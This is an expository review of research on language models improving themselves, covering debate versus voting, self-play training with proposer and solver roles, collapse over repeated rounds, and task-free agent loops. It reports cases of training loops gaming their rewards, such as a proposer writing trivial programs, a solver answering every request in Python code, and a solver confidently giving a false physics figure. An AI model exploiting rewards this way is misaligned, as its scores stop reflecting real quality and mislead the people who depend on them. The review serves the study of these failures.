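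If a verifier rewards only correct final answers, training discourages a model from changing correct answers to wrong ones and encourages checks that catch errors. The model gets this outside feedback during training and can keep checking its answers afterwards without it. A current model may therefore correct itself well, even though the 2023 results showed that GPT-3.5 couldn't.

In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tried an early form of such training, using supervised learning. A model with 7 billion weights attempted problems, and a larger model or a program pointed out the first mistake in each attempt and helped produce a corrected version. They then trained the small model on these corrections. They had to mix in many answers that needed no correction, because otherwise the model learned to revise answers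 that were already right.

The trained model got more accurate on all four tests, mostly because it got more answers right the first time. On multistep arithmetic, it scored 22.5%, of which self-correction contributed only 1.7 points. On logic puzzles, self-correction contributed 8.9 points out of about 48.5. Researchers can't divide up a reasoning model's final score like this unless they also record the answers it considered along the way, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model is good at catching its mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still treats a "self-correction blind spot" as a problem in language models.

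Some evidence suggests that long reasoning works better than conversation between instances. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small open models, including several trained to reason at length, and concluded that the most effective method in their experiments was long reasoning by each instance, followed by a vote. Models that reason at length also differ from the others in their training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of checking. But it does suggest that a second pass can help within a model's own reasoning and add little when another instance supplies it.

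### Several instances debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which several instances of a model first answer a question separately. The scaffold then shows each instance the others' answers and asks it to update its own. After a few rounds, the instances usually agree.

One of the questions asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance makes a mistake in its algebra and answers 225. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading this, the first instance corrects its number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the next round, it accepts 595.

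Du and colleagues had three instances of ChatGPT debate each question for two rounds. On 100 school maths problems, accuracy was 77% for one instance, 81% for a majority vote among three and 85% for debate. On arithmetic, accuracy was 69% for the vote and 82% for debate. But debate used nine answers per question (three initial ones and three in each round), while the vote used three.

Huang and colleagues repeated the school maths experiment with the same prompt and model on the full set of 1,319 problems. Debate scored 83.0%, a vote over three answers 82.5% and a vote over nine answers 88.2%. Debate generated nine answers but did about as well as voting on the first three. They didn't repeat the arithmetic test, where debate's advantage had been much larger.

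Ferreira and colleagues made the same comparison with their 23 models in 2026. They chose small models because the best models already get nearly everything right on these tests, so debate can improve their scores very little.

| Test | One answer | Debate, nine answers | Vote, nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
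| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate is clearly more accurate than a single answer, but not more accurate than the vote. Producing nine answers in a debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as producing nine separate ones, since each instance has to read what the others wrote, and it took 1.6 times as long. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that had made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts filled some models' contexts and left no room for a reply, and the scoring program marked the empty replies as wrong. Debate had seemed to score 1.84 points below the equivalent vote, but rerunning the affected tests with more room cut the gap to 0.06. Earlier studies that found debate harmful may have had the same problem.

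Other comparisons are mixed. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five kinds of debate on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler methods using one agent. In *MADIAVE* (2025), debate did beat simpler methods at inferring product properties that listings didn't state outright. With ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, debate scored 87.9%, a vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports that debate beat single models in 19 of 21 settings on questions about culture, but a single model is easier to beat than a vote.

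*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested whether three initial votes could predict which questions are worth debating. The votes could identify questions where debate did no harm, but not ones where it helped. On average, debate was only slightly better than voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

### Why copies drift towards the majority

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu show theoretically that when models have similar abilities or give similar responses, a debate can converge on the majority opinion. Copies of one model share its misconceptions, so an instance that reads two others making the same mistake has little reason to change its answer.

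Suppose three instances independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right, and after reading one another's answers they all adopt the majority's. The debate is then right 78% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote over nine independent answers. If each instance is usually wrong, debate and voting both make the result worse, as training on majority votes did with the question of whether 91 is prime.

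Another model of debate, which Ferreira and colleagues attribute to Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, treats it as a martingale. This is a random process whose expected next value is its current value. If $p_t$ is an instance's probability of answering correctly after round $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t.$$

Individual instances change their minds during discussion, but on average they get little or no closer to the right answer. In the 2026 experiments they improved slightly, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%.

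Models also adopt each other's answers too easily. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied teams of identical models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Instances adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and reading the others' reasoning led them to abandon up to 70% of answers that had been right. Debate was never more accurate than having each instance revise its own answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Du and colleagues had called their agents "agreeable", and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group can suddenly develop a shared bias once its members conform strongly enough.

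Hobbyists have seen something similar. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *GPT phoenix*, one user said that linking several chatbots "all ended in total silence after a few responses". The user thought this happened because they all ran on the same model, agreed with one another and had nothing to add. Another user passed messages between ChatGPT and Claude, which argued and then settled on a compromise after six exchanges. These are anecdotes, and they don't show whether the final answers were better. The second suggests that different models can still agree easily.

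### Mixing different models

Different models should at least make different mistakes. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40%, a restart interrupts her for 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered that the download would take 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT added 40 minutes of wasted downloading, 20 minutes of waiting and 100 minutes for the whole file, and got the correct answer, 160. A vote between the first two answers could not have produced it. Over 20 problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17. The test was small, and ChatGPT might have solved some of the extra problems on a second try by itself.

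Ferreira and colleagues tested mixing models on a much larger scale. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average. It scored higher in 83 of 320 comparisons, and the median difference was zero.

Mixing different models did make voting more accurate. On knowledge questions, some teams of weaker models beat their best member by 10 points or more. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points over the best member and voting gained 16.4. So it's worth asking several different models, but having them debate mostly adds computation. The other models' answers are also outside information for any one model, so this is no longer a model improving by questioning itself.

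Giving copies of one model different personalities is an easier way to create variety. Du and colleagues told instances to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy on academic questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. In the 2026 experiments, personas generally made small models worse. Teams of three nearly identical personas did the most harm, lowering scores on common-sense questions by 7.3 points, while teams with very different personas did less. The harm seems to come from playing a role at all, and it was smaller for stronger models.

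### Questions that a vote gets wrong

One result from these experiments looks better for debate, because the teams did not always follow the majority. When the majority was wrong after the first round, teams of identical models overturned it 42.9% of the time, and mixed teams 63.7% of the time.

But some wrong majorities occur by chance. If an instance is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, three instances produce a wrong majority in about a fifth of cases. Drawing six more answers and voting over all nine would overturn 70% of those wrong majorities without any discussion. Debate would show an advantage over voting if it could correct mistakes that the model makes most of the time.

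To test this, researchers could sample perhaps 50 answers to each question and pick out the questions where the most common answer is wrong. They could then give debate, self-revision and voting the same number of tokens on each question, using fresh samples so that chance errors in the first batch don't affect the comparison. They would also need to compare each method with a single answer, because voting can do worse than that on these questions. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over nine answers is right only about 10% of the time. A debate that was right 20% of the time would beat the vote but still do worse than a single answer. Researchers would also have to run each method on questions where the most common answer is right, to count how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

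On such questions in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, the right answer was often among the team's answers but lost the vote. A perfect judge choosing among those answers would have scored up to 32.3 points higher than the vote did.

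## Does training on self-made questions keep producing gains?

A majority vote over nine answers costs nine calls each time somebody asks a question. Training can make the gain permanent, because a model that has learned to give its majority answer straight away needs only one call. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tried this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. (This is neither the Huang group that worked on sharpening nor the one that tested self-correction.)

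Researchers gave PaLM the questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, but not the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question. The scaffold treated the most frequent answer as correct and trained the model on every solution that reached it. In one example, the question is what a family pays for a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Two of the three sample solutions reach $108, so the scaffold keeps them and discards the third, which leaves out the appetizer.

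| Training questions | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Written by the model | 66.2% | 78.1% |
| Written by people | 73.5% | 82.1% |

The best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1%, came from training on questions that people had written. A single answer from the trained model was nearly as accurate as the original model's majority vote, as expected from sharpening, but the trained model's vote was also more accurate. If the model had only learned to repeat its old majority answers, its vote should have stayed at about 74%, since sampling more than about 15 answers added little. Its reasoning on new questions must have improved too, which fits Wilson and colleagues' point that all the training questions change the same weights.

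Huang and colleagues showed PaLM ten real questions, had it write more, and kept only those it answered mostly the same way each time. Training on these produced about half the gain of training on real questions, perhaps partly because the filter removed the harder model-written questions. The team trained the model only once on each set, so we can't tell from this experiment whether more rounds would have helped.

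### A proposer and a solver

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses no example questions. A person writes one prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. One model then acts as both proposer and solver, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles.

In arithmetic and algebra, nothing outside the model checks the answers. The solver writes $N$ answers, and the scaffold treats the most frequent one as correct. The solver earns a point for each answer that matches it. The proposer earns a point only if at least two answers match but not all of them do, or $1 < c < N$, where $c$ is the number of matching answers.

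(The formula in the paper has $0 < c$, which is always true because the most frequent answer matches itself. The description of the experiments makes clear that at least two answers have to agree.)

After 20 training steps, the proposer wrote the question $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. The correct answer is about 235.69. With four answers per question, which is the number Chen and colleagues used, the rewards could come out like this:

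| The solver's four answers | Solver's rewards | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 235, 235, 235, 235 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 (too easy) |
| 235, 235, 235, 235.69 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 235, 235.69, 236, 124 | No real majority | 0 (too hard) |

In the middle row, training rewards three wrong answers and penalises the right one, and the proposer earns a point for a well-chosen question. This could easily happen. In the sample Chen and colleagues print, the solver did answer 235 because it rounded $384 \div 104$ down to 3.

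The proposer's reward is highest for questions that the solver answers the same way on some attempts but not all. Suppose the solver gives its most likely answer with probability $p$, and its other answers never match each other. The proposer then earns a point with probability $6p^2(1-p)^2 + 4p^3(1-p)$. This is 5% when $p$ is 0.1, about 70% when $p$ is 0.65, and 34% when $p$ is 0.9. The most likely answer doesn't have to be right, so the reward depends on how consistent the solver's answers are and is only weak evidence that the question is good.

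For programming, Chen and colleagues used a different check because running a program is much easier than writing one. The proposer writes a problem and five tests, each with an input and the expected output. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. The proposer earns a point if the program passes some tests but not all.

This brings in some outside feedback, but the model still writes the expected outputs, and the reward slightly favours a proposer that makes mistakes. Suppose the problem is to square every number in a list, and the proposer gets one of the five expected outputs wrong. A correct program then passes four tests and scores 0.8, and the proposer earns a point it wouldn't have earned with five correct tests.

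Chen and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 3 billion weights.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward for correct format only | 82.6% | 55.3% | Not tested |
| Self-play, proposer never trained | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Self-play, both roles trained | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

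A model can lose marks by putting a correct answer in the wrong place. The control in the format row rewards only correct placement, and it accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations but under 4 of the 16 gained on multiplication. Most of the gain in multiplication therefore came from practice with majority answers. Training the proposer hardly affected multiplication and seems to have helped more with the other two subjects.

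Writing questions during training also worked better than writing them in advance. When Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 arithmetic questions before training, the questions were less varied, despite instructions to vary the difficulty, and the solver learned less from them.

The self-play figures are the best accuracy reached within 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. A run that peaked at step 40 and then lost its gains would look the same in this table as one that stayed at its peak. The results therefore show that training on self-made questions can improve accuracy, but not whether the improvement lasts.

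### What replaces the answer key

Absolute Zero, another system from 2025, checks answers by running code. Its proposer writes short programs, and the solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. If the program were Plant's function, for instance, the solver might have to predict its value after seven steps. Running it would give 31, whatever the model believed. This verifier is very reliable, but it doesn't guarantee interesting questions. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the Absolute Zero team that the proposer tended to write trivial programs that returned their input.

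R-Zero, also from 2025, uses a majority vote. If $s$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is $\min(s, 1-s)$, which is highest when exactly half match. The scaffold then subtracts a penalty if many questions in the same batch are worded similarly. For example, a question with 50% agreement gets a reward of 0.5, but if it belongs to a cluster that makes up a fifth of the batch, a full-weight penalty of 0.2 reduces the reward to 0.3.

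Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use a separate reward model to score the replies, which lets them train on requests that have no single right answer. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's replies score badly.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares Absolute Zero and R-Zero on two sizes of Qwen3, a newer Alibaba model. The maths scores below are averages over seven tests. For Language Self-Play, the score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's. This score starts at a third because the original model wins, loses and ties equally often against itself.

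| System | Verifier | Weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A computer running code | 4 billion | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Absolute Zero | A computer running code | 8 billion | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 8 billion | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Language Self-Play | Separate reward model | 3 billion | 33% | 40.6% |

R-Zero's vote produced larger gains than Absolute Zero's computer check, even though only the vote can be wrong. This may be because R-Zero practises maths, the subject of the tests, while Absolute Zero practises code. The two are about level on Li and colleagues' overall average, which gives much more weight to three tests of general reasoning. R-Zero scores 34.6 and Absolute Zero 33.6 with 4 billion parameters, and they score 38.7 and 39.0 with 8 billion.

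A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written requests won 40.9% of comparisons, and Language Self-Play did about as well with the same reward model. Self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1%. The gains were uneven, and the model got worse at the kind of request chatbot users typically make.

Its proposer also drifted towards impossible requests, as we'd expect from a reward for low scores. After 1,000 iterations it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The solver replied that this was very hard "if not impossible", but designed one anyway. It said the water pressure at that depth was about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. A reward model that mainly recognises clear, well-organised replies might not catch such an error. Kuba and colleagues accept that the quality of the reward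 model's scores limits how good the solver can get.

In some early runs with an older reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that made sense. Kuba and colleagues then added a quality score. The original model, before this training, rates each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request is clear and the reply is useful. They write that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely". Their examples run to 1,500 iterations, but the win rates they report don't show how the model's quality changed during training.

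### From three rounds to 250 steps

R-Zero reported improvement over three rounds, with 45 training steps for the solver and 15 for the proposer. Li and colleagues ran the method for five rounds. The model with 4 billion weights fell from an average maths score of 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, losing nearly all of its gain. The model with 8 billion weights fell to 53.1, still about four points above its starting score.

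In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the smaller model for 15 rounds and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy peaked at round 4, stayed fairly level, and began to fall at round 9. It peaked at nearly the same time as in Li and colleagues' run but began to fall later, perhaps because the two groups used different tests.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind *Self-Questioning Language Models*) reports a much longer run, in which the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 kept improving for over 250 steps, with as many questions per step as R-Zero used.

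The system adds a judge, played by the same model. The judge writes an analysis of each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. An answer with any error gets at most 3. The judge also rates the questions. The proposer's reward is the average of three scores, each from 0 to 1: the question's quality, its difficulty (one minus the solver's average score) and its format.

If the proposer writes a clear question with a quality of 0.9 and the solver averages 0.4 on it, the proposer earns $(0.9 + 0.6 + 1)/3$, or 0.83. A nonsensical question with a quality of 0.2, on which the solver averages 0.1, still earns it $(0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3$, or 0.70. The reward therefore penalizes nonsense only lightly, but a filter keeps any question with a quality below 0.7 out of the solver's training pool.

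Most of the gain depended on the filter. The best version of Multi-Agent Evolve, which started from 967 human-written questions without answers, raised the average score on 22 tests from 55.3 to 59.9. Without the filter, it reached only 56.2. A version that started from 16 questions the model had written itself reached 58.5, compared with 57.7 for Absolute Zero in the same experiment.

This is good evidence that a model can usefully filter its own questions, but weaker evidence that a closed loop can go on improving. The training rewards the judge only for putting its score in the right format, so its judgement can improve only as a side effect of training the shared weights. If the judge and the solver share a misconception, nothing in the loop corrects it. The run lasted 250 steps without a collapse, more than five times as many as R-Zero's solver took in its three rounds, so decline within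 a few dozen steps isn't inevitable, but we still don't know how far performance can rise.

### Questions that only look different

Li and colleagues think R-Zero declines because its questions repeat the same problems in different words. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits there are among 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs, and another how many cars there are among 20 cars and motorbikes with 56 wheels. The questions share few words, but the calculation is identical and both answers are 8. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it treats them as different. It also compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse last round's questions without penalty.

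They tested this by tracking several measures of repetition as R-Zero ran. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged equivalent to an old one rose from 71% to 84%. This happened even though the repetition penalty fell over time, which would normally suggest that the questions were getting more varied.

R-Diverse is their attempt to fix this:

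1. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program that solves it, with names like "rabbits" replaced by $x$ and $y$.
2. Another program turns the code into a list of numbers, so that similar methods of solution get similar lists.
3. The scaffold saves these lists from every round and lowers the proposer's reward for a question that is too close to the saved ones.
4. The solver also practises on old questions, which make up 30% of its training set, so that it doesn't forget them.

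The average maths score then rose in each of five rounds, to 52.6 for the model with 4 billion weights and 56.5 for the one with 8 billion. Without the penalty based on saved questions and the practice on old ones, the smaller model reached only 49.6. The smaller model reached 50.5 when the scaffold compared questions by their wording, as R-Zero does. Both changes therefore seem to help, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation of the decline.

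The questions also got harder. On a sample from the first round, with GPT-4o supplying the correct answers, the original model got 47.5% right and the final model got 60.5%. On a sample from the fifth round, they got 39% and 50.5%.

Even so, R-Diverse only partly solved the problem. GPT-4o still classified 53% of its later questions as equivalent to earlier ones. Some scores also fell while the average rose. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, the larger model's score dropped from 17.7 to 12.2 between the third and fifth rounds. The five rounds also included only 75 training steps for the solver. R-Diverse got past the point where R-Zero declined, but Li and colleagues didn't run it for the 15 rounds that Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero.

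### Collapse with a reliable verifier

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that good questions and a reliable verifier are enough to prevent collapse. Repetitive questions and wrong majority answers may therefore not be its only causes. Lin, a researcher at Meta, trained Qwen2.5 on a fixed set of competitive programming tasks. A program ran each solution and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

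In one run of a model with 7 billion weights, the share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin made this run to show the shape of the curve, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the rise and fall recurred in further experiments with several random seeds and with both 3 and 7 billion weights. In those, Lin trained the model in ten stretches of 20 steps, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. With 7 billion weights, accuracy at the end of a stretch was typically about 17 percentage points below its peak in that stretch. In a small test of Gemma, a Google model, accuracy peaked at 33% and ended at zero.

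Lin argues that this happens because training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows its answers around fragile patterns that happened to earn rewards and overwrites its broader knowledge of programming. This would also explain why the model doesn't recover by itself. Once every attempt fails, every reward is zero, so the training program can't identify which attempts were better.

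It's hard to know how far this generalises. Developers have used program-checked rewards to build much better models, so a collapse like this can't be inevitable. Lin also used a very simple training method called REINFORCE. With GRPO, a common method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question, the 7-billion-weight model ended the ten stretches at 20.7% on average, compared with 11.8% for REINFORCE. But it still dropped about 17 points within each stretch. Limiting how far the weights could move didn't prevent the collapse either.

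Stopping early helped REINFORCE about as much as switching to GRPO did. Lin's scaffold kept the weights from the best step of each stretch and used that step to set the length of the next stretch, which raised the final figure to 22.2%. Combining early stopping with GRPO gave 17.0%, because one of the three runs collapsed in its last stretch.

Early stopping like this requires measuring the model's real accuracy. Lin's scaffold could measure this because a program marked every solution. A closed loop that relies on majority votes measures only agreement, so it could easily keep training past the peak without any sign of decline.

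### Measuring what is left to learn

Two papers from 2026 suggest watching the training data for signs that the model has run out of things to learn. Both use the term "learnable information gain" but define it differently.

Liu and colleagues, in a position paper from March, start from the idea that data can be useless for opposite reasons. A thousand copies of $2+2=4$ are too predictable to teach anything, and a thousand random digits contain no pattern to learn. Learnable information is the structure in between, which a model with limited size and computing power can pick up and reuse. To estimate it, they train a model on the data and add up how much its surprise at each token falls:

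$$S \approx \sum_i \left[\log \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(z_i)}\right].$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th token, $P_i$ is the model's prediction before it has trained on that token, and $P_{\text{final}}$ is the fully trained model's prediction. If the model's surprise at a new kind of puzzle falls from 2 bits per token to 1.2 bits after training, $S$ is 800 bits over 1,000 tokens. For random digits, surprise stays at about 3.3 bits per token, so $S$ is roughly zero. $S$ is very close to the learning-progress reward from research on curiosity. The gain is how much $S$ rises from one round of self-play to the next.

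Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop soon stops producing this gain because its questions, answers and feedback all come from the same weights. At first the model can learn from itself because asking and checking are often easier than solving. For example, it can easily multiply two large primes and then try to recover them from the product. But as the model gets better at solving, the old kinds of question become routine. A model of fixed size can also learn only a limited amount of structure.

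They tested part of this with the three kinds of coding task from Absolute Zero. Over repeated rounds, their estimate of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's questions fell into a few patterns. A computer checked the answers, so wrong votes can't explain the result. They describe the experiments as small and diagnostic, and acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable structure isn't always useful. Their requirement that $S$ keep rising seems too strong, since a steady supply of new structure should be enough to keep a model learning.

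Wang and colleagues' version, from September, is easier to use during training. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how surprising the next round's text is to the small model, compared with the text it was trained on:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

$D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average surprise per token. If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, $C_t$ equals $\text{KL}(D_t \,\|\, D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1})$. The KL divergence measures how much the mix of text has changed from one round to the next, and $H$ measures how varied the text is.

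Suppose each question is a single symbol for its type, and 90% of one round's questions are about legs and 10% are about trains. A model fitted perfectly to that round has a loss of 0.15 bits on a legs question and 3.32 bits on a train question, or 0.47 on average. If the next round is split evenly, the model's average loss rises to 1.74 bits, so $C_t$ is 1.27. If the round after that is also split evenly, $C_t$ is zero because the mix hasn't changed. If the questions then go back to 90% legs, $C_t$ is still zero, although the mix has changed a lot, because the drop in variety exactly cancels the positive KL term. This is useful because a proposer gets no credit for returning to the type of question it used to ask most.

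In the 15-round run of R-Zero, $C_t$ reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before the decline. Four common warning signs, including variety of wording and spread of rewards, fluctuated without giving a clear signal. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for five other methods. They attribute the decline to a late phase in which the model keeps training on what it can already produce, and so distils its own confident answers, including its mistakes.

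Their rule stops training when $C_t$ has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. In this run, it would have stopped training at around round 4, close to the peak. Unlike Lin's rule, it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They also give more weight during training to questions and answers to which the small model assigns low probability.

The weakness is that surprising text isn't always learnable. If the proposer wrote random strings, the small model would predict them badly and $C_t$ would go up. The solver's answers to random strings would probably vary, so the vote would filter out most of these strings, but subtler kinds of noise might get through. Liu and colleagues' measure handles noise better because it counts only surprise that training can remove. Neither measure checks whether the answers are true, so a model that gradually learned to call 91 prime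 would count as learning under both.

### What has kept the gains going

Some remedies bring in outside information and others only make better use of what the model already has. Here are the longest results for each, with the outside help they needed:

| Remedy | Outside help | Weights | Longest result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise repeated methods (R-Diverse) | Separate models compare questions but don't mark answers | 4 and 8 billion | Still rising after 5 rounds |
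| Filter questions by quality (Multi-Agent Evolve) | None for answers; best version began with 967 human-written questions | 3 billion | Over 250 steps |
| Stop when the text holds nothing new (Wang and colleagues) | None needed to decide when to stop | 4 billion | Warned of the decline in a 15-round run |
| Add a quality score (Language Self-Play) | A separate reward model | 3 billion | Examples up to 1,500 iterations |
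| Keep the best weights and stop early (Lin) | Fixed tasks and a program that marks answers | 7 billion | 200 steps, with losses within each stretch |

Among the nearly closed loops, R-Diverse has the strongest evidence of lasting gains, because Li and colleagues measured accuracy after every round and ran R-Zero alongside it. Multi-Agent Evolve ran longer but without as direct a comparison. Stopping training at the right time prevents the losses but can't produce further gains. Wang and colleagues suggest that training could continue after that point on outside data, though the loop would then no longer be nearly closed.

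Outside information clearly makes the gains larger. Human-written questions worked better than self-made ones for PaLM, and also gave Multi-Agent Evolve a small advantage. It's less clear that outside information makes the gains last, since Lin's model collapsed even with human-written tasks and a reliable verifier. A stronger teacher doesn't always produce better results either. On the 8-billion-weight model, Socratic-Zero, which gets questions from an outside model, averaged 56.1 on the maths tests, slightly below R-Diverse's 56.5.

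Liu and colleagues suggest that when the solver keeps failing at something, the proposer should search outside sources for relevant documents and write questions that require them. A few existing systems already write questions from collections of documents. Liu and colleagues also suggest making the model larger, or letting it reason for longer, as the material gets harder. Both ideas are sensible, but they didn't test whether either one makes the gains last.

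The models in these multi-round experiments had at most 8 billion weights. Chen and colleagues expect Multi-Agent Evolve to work better with larger models, which know more and can write better questions. PaLM was far larger and gained from its own questions, but only over a single round. A larger model might also have fewer misconceptions for a vote to reinforce. But it would start closer to its ceiling on most tests, leaving less for self-play to add.

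## What do models do when the loop runs without a task?

The loops in the last two sections had a question to answer or a score to raise. If a programmer removes both and leaves the scaffold running, each call still returns text. Researchers have mainly studied this text by giving one agent a memory and no task, or by connecting two instances and letting them talk.

### A memory, an operator and no task

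In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider built a loop in which a model can reason, use tools and write a final response. The scaffold then immediately calls the model again with the full history, and the final response serves as a private note for the next cycle. The model can write, read, search and delete stored notes, and it can message a human operator, who answers but doesn't start conversations. It can't browse the web or run code.

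In the prompt, Szeider calls the model an "autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and says it can do what it wants. He adds that it exists in cycles, has persistent memories, and "must proactively choose what to explore". The general part of the prompt ends with "Enjoy!"

He ran six leading 2025 models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. The last column gives the average number of messages each model sent to the operator per run.

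| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Theories about its own nature | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | |

One of the o3 runs shows the first pattern. The model decided to build up a knowledge base and started with ant colonies. Ants leave a scent, called a pheromone, on good routes, and programmers have copied this method to search for short paths. By the fifth cycle, the model had proposed a "negative pheromone" that marks bad routes and written an algorithm that uses it. It then worked through a two-path example mathematically, planned a test in a simulated grid and wrote the program. It couldn't run the program,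 so in the last cycle it traced the code by hand and listed four bugs to fix. Each cycle built on earlier ones, so this looks like accumulation, but nothing outside the model checked the algorithm.

The second pattern is stranger. One Gemini agent collected its ideas about its purpose and surroundings into a "self-model" and then tested whether it could predict itself. It predicted that it would open the ninth cycle by messaging the operator about complex systems. It opened by reading its self-model instead, and reported "a strong internal pull" to do so. For the next test it predicted only the kind of action it would take, which is easier to get right. (The prediction was in its context the whole time, so it could have made the prediction come true simply by following it.)

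In the third pattern, a Claude Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. It applied the puzzle to its own identity, then moved to Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof. When the operator questioned that connection, the agent acknowledged a "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories of consciousness.

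### How much the model decided

Three of the six models each showed a single pattern in all of its runs. Assigning the 18 labels at random would produce this result for three or more models less than 2% of the time, so the model affects the pattern.

Szeider goes further and claims that some models adopt a pattern "deterministically", but three runs can't establish that. A model that starts a project only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of starting one in all three runs. He also set the randomness of word choice close to zero, which should make repeated runs more alike, although Grok, whose randomness was set to exactly zero, was the only model that showed all three patterns. He also drew the categories from the same runs that he sorted into them. Grok's project, which was to engineer emotions as functions of its memory, could almost as easily have gone in another category.

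He attributes this to training, which seems to have given OpenAI's models a strong bias towards completing tasks and delivering something, so they make up a task when they don't have one. He doesn't claim that any of the models is self-aware.

### What the prompt and the operator put in

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that every open-ended agent still picks its own goals within a prompt, even if its only instruction is as vague as maximising its long-term creative impact.

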